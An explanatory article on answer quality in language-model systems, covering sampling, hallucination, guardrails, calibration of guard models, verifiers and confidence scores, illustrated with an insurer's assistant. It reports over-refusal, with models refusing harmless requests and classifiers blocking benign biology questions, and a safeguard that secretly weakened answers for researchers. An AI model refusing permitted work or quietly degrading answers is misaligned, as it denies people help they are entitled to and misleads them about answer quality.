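# Output quality beyond safety filtering: confidence scores, calibration and explanation in AI systems

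## How a language model's answer is produced and screened

Companies that offer a language model to customers usually add checks that block unacceptable output, such as threats or private data. These checks compare each answer with a list of forbidden content, so they don't stop a wrong answer that matches nothing on the list. Researchers have proposed several techniques for the errors that remain. A system can give each answer a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be right, and developers can adjust the scores to match the observed share of right answers (calibration). The system can also decline to answer when the score is low (abstention), or supply an explanation or source so that readers can judge the answer. These techniques depend on how a language model generates text and on what the existing checks test.

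### From question to text

A language model is a program that takes text and computes, for every possible token, the probability that it comes next. A token can be a short word, a fragment of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The starting text, or prompt, contains the user's question and usually some instructions from the company that runs the service.

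Suppose a customer asks the assistant on an insurer's website about the deductible for water damage, and the answer so far reads "Your deductible is $". The model gives a probability of 0.6 to "500", 0.3 to "250" and 0.1 to "1000". The software then draws one of them at random in those proportions, a step known as sampling. If ten customers with the same policy asked the same question, on average six would be told $500, three $250 and one $1,000.

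A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the three probabilities above become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

In practice, even T = 0 does not guarantee the same text twice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, on an open model from the Qwen3 family. The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differ because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order depends on how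 many other requests the server is handling. With code that keeps the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

When a model's answers vary between runs, they may still be compatible, as "Queens" and "New York City" are, since Queens is part of the city. Variation can also show that the model is guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

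### Training

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that come next in the text. The resulting base model imitates the distribution of that text, and pretraining does not check whether any sentence is true.

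Better training text would not remove the problem, according to Kalai and colleagues. Their argument compares generating text with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any base model can act as a sorter on this set: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

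error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true ones at that threshold. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. A birthday that never occurs in the training text follows no pattern, so the sorter can do little better than a coin toss, and the bound on the error rate becomes high. One consequence is easy to state: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

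The theorem assumes that δ is small, which the paper argues is normal after pretraining. It still allows for systems that make no errors, such as a program that always outputs "I don't know", though such a program is a very bad model of text.

Post-training, the second stage, turns the base model into an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict their choices. Further training then makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A variant called direct preference optimization trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

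Preference training has mixed effects on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that both methods reduce some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. However, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which human raters often preferred confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. These findings are compatible because a rater who recognises a conspiracy theory will mark it down, but the same rater may have no way to check a birthday and so judge that answer mostly on style.

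The other main method replaces the rater with a program that checks whether the answer is correct. The program compares the model's final answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs tasks with answers that a program can check, and an insurer's correspondence contains few of those. It also encourages guessing, because "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

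A model has no information about things missing from its training data, such as one customer's policy. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and copies them into the prompt before the model runs. The insurer's assistant would fetch the customer's policy schedule and the clause on water damage. The search may still return last year's version of the clause, or the model may write something that the passage does not support.

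### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". It also mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting research with invented court cases that they had believed were real.

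Hallucinations differ from gibberish and spelling mistakes in being plausible, which makes them hard for readers to catch. A hallucination can contradict the outside world, as the birthdays did, or the prompt itself. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

Some authors and companies use "hallucination" differently, to mean any statement that a given source does not support. By that definition, a true sentence is a hallucination if the retrieved document does not support it, but a false sentence copied from an outdated document is not. The difference matters for an insurer because its documents change every year.

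Hallucinations have probably become rarer. AAP's February 2026 press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, lists them among the failures that "have become less common".

### Guardrails and where they sit

A guardrail is any check around a model that can block, change or flag its inputs or outputs at run time. Training shapes what the model tends to write; a guardrail acts on one particular message. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for a widely known guardrail library, sorts them by position:

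- Input guardrails act on the user's message before the model receives it. They can reject the message or alter it, for instance by masking a bank account number.
- Retrieval guardrails filter the documents that the search returns.
- Dialogue guardrails keep a conversation on a set course over several turns.
- Execution guardrails test the model's calls to other software, such as a request to open a claim, together with the results.
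- Output guardrails test the finished answer before the user sees it.

Input and output guardrails are the most common kinds. An output filter here means a guardrail that checks whether an answer belongs to a listed class of unacceptable outputs.

The simplest screening method is a rule. *Create your guardrail*, the manual for Amazon's guardrail service, describes word filters that block exact matches to a list of words, such as profanities or competitors' names. It also describes regular expressions, which are patterns that match any string with a given format, such as two letters followed by eight digits. Rules are fast and predictable, but an exact-match list misses misspellings.

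Format checks test whether an answer has the required structure. Software that passes the model's output to another program often needs fixed fields, such as "covered" with the value true or false and "deductible" with a number between 0 and 5,000. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes the model's output follow such a template, and warns that the results "can still contain mistakes". A deductible of 250 fits the template even if it is not the customer's actual deductible. The template can also cause errors, because the model may invent values to fill the fields when the user's message is unrelated to them.

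Most content filtering relies on classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to give a text a score between 0 and 1 for each category on a list. OpenAI's *Moderation* covers thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. In its worked example, the classifier gives a frame from a war film 0.86 for violence, which it flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not flag. These scores measure how likely the content is to belong to a category of harm, not how likely an answer is to be correct, although the manuals call both "confidence".

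Someone has to choose the threshold that turns the score into a decision. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is 0.43 or higher. Below that, it sends the prompt for review if no label has a probability above 0.55, and allows everything else. A prompt with an unsafe score of 0.40 and no other label above 0.40 therefore goes to review. Under the stricter threshold of 0.35 that the developers keep for deployment, the same classifier refuses the same prompt.

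Commercial services often give users a choice of filter strengths instead of showing the underlying confidence score. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the "low" setting blocks only content that the classifier marks as harmful with high confidence, "medium" also blocks medium-confidence cases, and "high" also blocks low-confidence ones.

Classifiers also differ in when they score an answer. OpenAI's classifier scores an answer only once it is complete. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) scores the answer at every token as the model writes it. It raises an alarm after one token with a very high score or two in a row above a lower threshold, and the alarm then stays on. Its developers chose this rule because filters that require a long run of high scores cannot catch a harmful answer of a few words.

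A second language model can also serve as a judge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two models that take a written policy and the content to be checked, reason about how the policy applies, and return a label. In the set-up that Mozilla.ai documents in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the judge receives the policy as its instructions and ends its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. The insurer could forbid a new topic by editing a paragraph of the policy, whereas an ordinary classifier would need new labelled examples. However, each answer requires a second model run, and the judge can itself be wrong.

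A few guardrails check for more than listed harms. Amazon's grounding check compares an answer with the retrieved passages and can block the answer if it departs from them. Amazon's automated reasoning check tests an answer against logical rules that the company using it has written, such as the deadline for reporting a claim. Both come closer to testing correctness, but only against the documents and rules that the company supplies.

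Developers usually combine several of these safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, which means placing safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage.

### False positives and false negatives

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks a permitted item and a false negative when it lets a prohibited item through. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items it blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of prohibited items it lets through.

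*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines a policy as a set B of forbidden outputs. A guard is sound if it blocks every output in B that the model produces on any prompt, and permissive if it passes every output outside B. A guard can trivially be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, but achieving both is difficult. Moving a threshold mostly trades one kind of error, passing forbidden outputs, for the other, blocking allowed ones, or vice versa.

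Current filters miss unsafe answers and flag safe ones at worrying rates. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models. The one with the best balance on final answers, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.60% of the unsafe answers and flagged 14.76% of the safe ones. The benchmark includes disguised prompts, some in cipher, so error rates might well be lower on an insurer's ordinary traffic.

Many false positives come from alarming words in harmless sentences. The guard model WildGuard correctly classified only 77.03% of a set of prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito", according to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents a competing model.

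Filters can still be effective at blocking harmful prompts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that a language model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts with no external filter, and 17 with an input filter at a threshold of 0.50. The same filter also blocked 24 prompts from a set of safe ones.

### The insurer's 1,000 questions

Suppose the insurer's assistant answers 1,000 questions, and a claims specialist then reads every answer with the customer's policy at hand. The numbers are invented. The specialist puts each answer in exactly one group, and prohibited answers go in the first group whether or not they are true.

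| Group | Answers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | 10 | Details of another customer's claim |
| Permitted but wrong | 150 | A deductible of $250 where the policy has $500 |
| Permitted and right | 840 | The correct deductible, with the conditions that apply |

Some of the 150 wrong answers are hallucinations, and others repeat an outdated document or apply the right clause to the wrong kind of damage. They are polite, contain no private data, and fit the template for an answer. The insurer's output filter tests only for hallucinations.

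## Filtering out bad answers and ensuring good ones

Suppose the insurer runs its assistant's 1,000 answers through an output filter that checks only for prohibited content, such as other customers' data, and not for hallucinations or other errors. The filter blocks 9 of the 10 prohibited answers and mistakenly blocks 10 correct ones.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
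| Prohibited | 10 | 1 |
| Permitted but wrong | 150 | 150 |
| Permitted and right | 840 | 830 |
| Total | 1,000 | 981 |
| Share right | 84.0% | 84.6% |

The filter cuts the number of prohibited answers customers see from ten to one, but it hardly changes how often the assistant is right. Even a filter that blocked all ten prohibited answers and nothing else would raise the share of right answers only from 84.0% to 84.8%. If the filter mistakenly blocked 48 right answers instead of 10, the share would fall to just below 84.0%.

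These error rates are invented, but real ones can be similar. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, assesses each conversation for harm right after answering. The assessments flag conversations for later review and block nothing. They catch 78% of the harmful conversations that a heavier classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The insurer's filter catches 90% and wrongly blocks 10 of 990 permitted answers, which is also about 1%. At these rates, about half of the answers the filter blocks (10 of 19) are permitted, because permitted answers outnumber prohibited ones by 99 to 1.

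### Why a pass says little about correctness

An output filter tests whether an answer belongs to one of its listed classes. Most wrong answers belong to none of them and so pass the filter. Passing is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

A filter by definition tests for listed classes of output, but whether most wrong answers fall outside those classes is an empirical question that depends on the list. None of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's moderation classifier is for false statements. A list can still catch some errors. For example, an insurer that forbids its assistant to promise payment will block some false promises. But no list of topics or phrases can separate "Your deductible is $250" from "Your deductible is $500", and an insurer should expect errors like this more than any other kind.

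The conclusion also depends on which mistakes the filter makes, because a pass is evidence of correctness only if right answers pass more often than wrong ones. In the example, 830 of the 840 right answers (98.8%) and all 150 wrong ones pass. Among permitted answers, a pass is therefore very weak evidence of an error, since filtering lowers the share of right answers from 84.8% to 84.7%. The small gain in the table comes entirely from removing prohibited answers.

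### Filters that test for correctness

The argument is about what a filter tests for, not about blocking in general. A guardrail can run any test its developers can build, including a verifier that checks whether an answer is correct.

One option is to check each answer against the documents the search returned. NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* demonstrates such a guardrail on the support assistant of an imaginary online shop. A scoring system from the company Cleanlab takes the draft answer and the prompt, which includes the shop's policy document, and returns a trustworthiness score. If the score is below 0.7, the customer gets an apology and a transfer to another agent instead of the draft.

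The post works through three customer questions:

- A customer asks for a refund on an item that has no defect. The draft says that unused, unworn items may qualify and final-sale items may not. It scores 0.92, and the customer receives it.
- A customer wants to return nose rings. The draft says that the policy excludes jewellery, including nose rings. The policy excludes earrings and never mentions nose rings, so the draft scores 0.58 and the guardrail blocks it.
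- A customer asks for a phone number. The draft says that the assistant can't provide one. The policy contains no contact details, and the draft scores 0.45, so the guardrail blocks it too.

The nose-ring case is a success. The draft is polite and plausible, and no list of harms would catch it. The other two cases are less convincing. The reply about the phone number contains nothing false, yet it gets the lowest score of the three. The refund answer gets the highest, although it leaves out the policy's 30-day limit on free returns, so a customer in week six could easily think a free return was still possible. Three cases that a vendor picked also can't establish an error rate.

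A check of this kind could still help the insurer far more than a list of harms does. Suppose that 90 of the 150 wrong answers depart from the retrieved documents, and the other 60 agree with a document that is out of date or covers the wrong kind of damage. If a document check blocks 80 of the 90, plus 40 right answers by mistake, 861 answers remain, of which 1 is prohibited, 70 are wrong and 790 are right. The share of right answers rises from 84.6% to 91.8%, but 40 more customers don't get a right answer that the assistant had already written. The check can't catch the 60 wrong answers that match a bad document.

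For computer code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Say the insurer asks a model to write a function that computes a payout from a loss and a deductible, then tests it on two cases. A loss of $2,000 with a deductible of $500 should give $1,500, and a loss of $800 with a deductible of $250 should give $550. A function that subtracts the deductible from the loss passes both tests. But for a loss of $300 and a deductible of $500, it returns −$200 when the payout should be zero.

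A formal proof covers every input instead of a chosen few. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of a logic, and programmers can use one to show that code meets a written specification. Barring a bug in the checker, rejecting all code without an accepted proof ensures that the remaining code meets the specification. But the guarantee covers only the written requirements. If the insurer's specification requires only that the payout equal the loss minus the deductible, the checker will accept a proof for the function that returns −$200, because the specification omits the requirement that a payout is never negative.

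Most of what an insurer's assistant writes has no such specification anyway. It's easy to state what a payout function should compute, but very hard to define formally what makes a letter about water damage accurate, complete and clear.

### Choosing among several answers

A verifier can also pick an answer instead of blocking one. In best-of-n selection, the system samples n answers to the same question, the verifier scores each one, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Suppose each sampled answer independently has a 30% chance of being right. If the verifier never errs, five samples give the user a right answer with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

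Assuming that the five answers are independent is optimistic. If the model has learned a wrong fact or the search has returned the wrong clause, all five may contain the same error.

Now give the verifier one weakness. Let 30% of answers be right, 69% be wrong in ways that the verifier detects, and 1% be wrong but so persuasive that the verifier scores them above any right answer. The user gets a right answer if the n samples include no persuasive error and at least one right answer. The chance that no sample is a persuasive error is 0.99ⁿ. That includes the cases in which every sample is detectably wrong, which have probability 0.69ⁿ. So

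probability of a right answer = 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ.

The chance of selecting a correct answer is 30.0% with one sample, 79.5% with five and 88.0% with ten, then falls to 60.5% with fifty and 36.6% with a hundred. Beyond ten, more samples mostly add chances to draw a persuasive error, and the verifier will select even one such error over any correct answer. This verifier would look excellent in a test on randomly chosen answers, because only one in a hundred fools it, but picking the top-scoring answer from many samples makes such an error much more likely to be selected. Training an assistant to score highly with a reward model carries the same risk, because training is also a search for high scores.

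The decline comes from taking the *highest* score. A system that stops at the first answer the verifier accepts would do better here. Of every 31 answers the verifier accepts, 30 are right, so the user gets a right answer about 97% of the time, however many attempts it takes. But if the model can't answer a question at all, only persuasive errors can pass, and a system that keeps trying will eventually return one.

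### Good for whom

Any test of correctness needs someone to decide what counts as a good answer, and that depends on the user. "Yes, your policy covers burst pipes" may be true and still be a bad answer for a customer who has two days left to report the damage. The same sentence would be adequate for a claims specialist who knows the deadline. The acceptable error rate also depends on the stakes. An assistant that is wrong once in twenty answers could be useful to an employee who checks every draft, but the insurer shouldn't let it send letters refusing claims.

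In *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, Das Antar, Huan and Banovic test guardrails against the expectations of expert users. Their guardrails are instructions that engineers add to the prompt, for instance to counter a known bias. An engineer first collects cases with the outcomes that experts would want. For each guardrail, the method then estimates the probability with which the system should switch it on to make the model's outputs resemble the experts'. An estimate well above 0.5 favours using the guardrail, and one well below favours dropping it. The researchers tried the method on judging résumés and on predicting whether offenders would reoffend, and included some deliberately useless guardrails. With the guardrails that the method selected, the model's outputs were closer to the experts' than with no guardrails.

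Measuring each guardrail's contribution is sensible, since some guardrails add biases of their own. However, the estimate is based on comparing overall distributions of outcomes. If the experts rate 40 of 100 résumés as strong, a model that picks a different 40 fits just as well by that measure. An engineer who wants the right verdict on each résumé also has to check the individual verdicts.

### How well guard models know their own reliability

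A filter's score would be more useful if it showed how far to trust the filter's verdict. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested this in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, using nine guard models from 2023 and 2024 and 12 public datasets. They grouped each model's verdicts by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a guard model reports 95% confidence in each of 100 verdicts and 75 are correct, the gap is 20 percentage points.

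Liu and colleagues treat an average gap above 10% as poor, and every model's average was above that. The averages ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for Llama-Guard on users' prompts, and from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier built on Llama 2 on models' answers. The models tended to be overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. The gap also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, so a company can't assume that a figure from a public benchmark will hold for its own customers.

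Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the scores without retraining the models, with mixed results. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme by the same factor, only cut Llama-Guard's average gap on prompts from 28.5% to 26.3%, and it raised MD-Judge's gap on answers from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration measures a guard's bias on a blank input and corrects for it. This helped five of the six models that judge prompts, but WildGuard's gap rose from 14.4% to 24.1%, and MD-Judge's gap on answers almost tripled.

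Another experiment casts doubt on whether these models measure the safety of answers. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe questions, replaced every answer with a single blank space, and had three Llama-Guard models classify the answers. A blank answer can't be unsafe, but Llama-Guard 3 gave it an average 62.9% probability of being safe after a safe question and 16.4% after an unsafe one, so its scores largely reflected the question.

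Newer guard models may be better calibrated, but that wouldn't help with the insurer's 150 wrong answers, which are all permitted.

### The cost of blocking too much

The insurer's filter lowers output quality by blocking the ten right answers. Quality also falls when the model refuses a harmless request because training has made it too cautious, which researchers call over-refusal.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) refused harmless prompts, and how often they complied with harmful ones. A language model judged the responses. These are five of the results on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look risky, together with harmful ones:

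| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Complied with harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

The two rates were practically uncorrelated across all 21 models (−0.03). The differences between models evidently depend more on how well each one distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones than on where it sets its threshold. Qwen-2.5-7B does well on both rates, while Airavata-7B does badly on both.

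As with filters, sensitive words in innocent requests trigger many of the needless refusals. Llama-3-8B refused to help set up a website for debate about free speech. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. These rates overstate the problem for ordinary use, because the prompts in OR-Bench resemble unsafe ones by design. Llama-3-8B refused 2.80% of a set of prompts drawn from Wikipedia.

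Commercial developers sometimes block too much on purpose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted the safeguards were stricter than ideal. That average doesn't show which users are most affected. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist describes being moved to the weaker model in launch week for asking "What is protein?"

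Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, and that it preferred this to delaying the release by weeks or months. In the company's own tests, the August update reduced how often biology questions were switched to a weaker model by about 85%, though questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the switch.

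A classifier can produce fewer false positives because its policy permits more requests, even if it hasn't become more accurate. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because the policy now lets users search for software vulnerabilities. Results also vary between models from the same company. In Anthropic's cybersecurity-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

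Anthropic charges users for certain requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, including those that its biology classifier blocks. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of these interventions.

Switching to a weaker model is better than refusing, as long as the user knows about it. Fable 5 originally also had a safeguard that silently weakened its answers to people who wanted help building competing language models. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers objected to both the weaker answers and the secrecy. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it. A hidden safeguard like this is worse than an ordinary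 false positive because it lowers the quality of an answer without giving the user a reason to doubt it.

Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more good answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to grade the responses of a small, older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, to 200 harmless prompts. After standard fine-tuning, the model refused 19.5% of the prompts and answered the other 80.5%, but only 68.5% of all 200 received an answer that scored at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and correctness. A training method aimed at over-refusal cut refusals by 5 percentage points and raised the share of useful answers by 4 points.

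### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals in 2025. It had trained its earlier models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how fragile this was, using a technical question about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutral wording of the question but refused outright when the wording sounded more suspicious.

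The replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general where details could do harm, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer a reward

r = h × s,

where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Take a question that has both legitimate and dangerous uses. A detailed answer that breaks the policy might have h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1. A general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, so training pushes the model towards it.

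Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The models in one pair differed only in safety training, while those in the other, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. In the first pair, the model trained to give safe completions was safer than its counterpart on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and about as safe on other prompts. Its helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale, where it offered warnings and alternatives instead of only refusing.

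Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

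OpenAI ran these tests on its own method. The controlled pair gives the better evidence, and its gains are smaller. The automatic helpfulness scores also cover only answers that a grader had marked as safe, so the two models' averages come from somewhat different sets of answers. Later work has taken up the general idea without settling how well OpenAI's version works. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, leaves unchanged which requests a model refuses and tries to make the refusals more explanatory and constructive.

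Unlike a filter, safe completions bring answer quality into safety training, but here quality means helpfulness. The top grade on OpenAI's evaluation scale goes to an answer that "fully addresses the request with clear, detailed, on-point guidance", and accuracy isn't a stated criterion in any of the four grades. Like a human rater who can't check a birthday, a grader that has never seen the customer's policy would probably give full marks to a clear, friendly answer that gets the deductible wrong.

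## Confidence scores: what they measure and how they are obtained

In the insurer's example, the claims specialist had to read all 1,000 answers to find the 150 wrong ones. With good confidence scores, the specialist could start with the lowest-scoring answers and perhaps stop early. But a score is the probability of a particular event, so the right score for an answer depends on which event the developers mean.

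### Which event the score refers to

The smallest event that can be assigned a probability is the choice of the next token. For example, the insurer's assistant might have a 0.6 chance of writing "500" as the deductible. This probability describes what the software is likely to write, which may differ from what the policy contains. If the search had returned last year's policy schedule, the model might assign a probability of 0.99 to an outdated figure.

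The insurer usually wants the probability that the finished response is right. For a long letter, a single number is too coarse, because nine claims may be true and the tenth false. A score for each claim would help the specialist find the false one. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the claims and contradicted five. The model's average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones. The false claims mostly ranked below the true ones, but a reader who sees 0.83 is unlikely to suspect an error. Five errors are too few for a reliable estimate.

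A score can also refer to the question instead of the response. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, define a model's success rate on a question as the share of its answers that would be right if it answered the question repeatedly. They call agreement between scores and success rates "capability calibration", and agreement between scores and the correctness of individual responses "response calibration".

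Suppose the customer's deductible really is $500. The model's success rate on the question is then 0.6, and a perfect question-level score is 0.6 whichever answer the customer gets. A perfect response-level score is 1 for "$500" and 0 for any other amount. Yang and colleagues prove that, for squared errors,

question-level error = average response-level error − variance of correctness.

With a score of 0.6, the average response-level error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The variance of correctness is 0.6 × 0.4, also 0.24, so the question-level error is zero and all of the response-level error comes from the randomness of sampling.

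Question-level scores are suited to decisions made before the model answers, such as how many attempts to make. From the success rate, developers can compute the probability that at least one of several attempts is right, as in the best-of-n example. Yang and colleagues predicted this probability for the model Qwen3-8B on a standard set of mathematics problems. When they used the correctness of one sampled response as the score, the mean squared error of the prediction rose from 0.05 for one attempt to 0.15 for 64, because one unlucky response leads to a prediction of failure however many attempts follow. When they used an estimate of the success rate instead, the error fell from 0.05 to 0.01.

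However, a question-level score can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question, and standard tests may not reveal this. One common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. They scored each answer by its question's true success rate, regardless of what the answer was. The scores were almost perfectly calibrated and reached an AUROC of 0.83, because easy questions have more right answers than hard ones. An insurer that checks individual answers should therefore also test whether a score changes when the answer does.

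### From steps to whole tasks

Some AI systems carry out tasks with several steps. To settle an insurance claim, for example, an assistant might read the policy, look up the payment history, compute the payout and write to the customer. High confidence scores for the individual steps don't imply a high score for the whole task. If a task has 20 independent steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, all 20 succeed about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

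Real steps are rarely independent. If a task has 20 steps and each fails 2% of the time, the success rate can be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 98% when the failures all fall in the same 2% of tasks, and 60% when no two fall in the same task, since 20 × 2% = 40% of tasks then fail. These figures apply when one failed step spoils the task, so a system that detects and repairs its mistakes can do better.

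When one step depends on another, the probability that both succeed equals the probability that the first succeeds times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested whether a model's scores obey this rule, using two-step questions similar to "What is the deductible on the plan that this customer holds?" The score was the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. On average, the score for the whole question differed from the product of the step scores by 0.26. On 31% of the questions, the model's score was lower for the second step alone than for the whole question, even though the prompt for the second step included the solution to the first. The second step alone should be easier, so at least one of the two scores must be wrong. An insurer that wants to know how often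 its assistant settles claims correctly should measure that directly instead of multiplying step scores.

### Token probabilities

Methods for obtaining confidence scores differ in how much access to the model they need. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods. Eleven use only the model's written output, and 16 need its token probabilities or other internal numbers. A company that rents a model through a commercial service may have only the text, although some services also return token probabilities.

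Token probabilities require the least extra computation of any source of a score, because the software already computes them to write the answer. Developers then combine them into one number. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the product, 0.41, is the probability of that exact text. But the product shrinks with every extra token, so long answers score low even when they are right. Many developers therefore use an average, such as the arithmetic mean (0.77 in this example) or the geometric mean (0.74).

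However token probabilities are averaged, the score measures how predictable the wording is. If a model is equally likely to write "Queens" and "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace, each answer gets 0.5, although the uncertainty may be only about which name to use. The score can also be too high when a model reasons before it answers. *CLSGen* (2026) warns that token probabilities don't reflect the whole reasoning process. Once the model has written a page of argument ending in "so the deductible is", the next token may be almost certain even if the argument is wrong.

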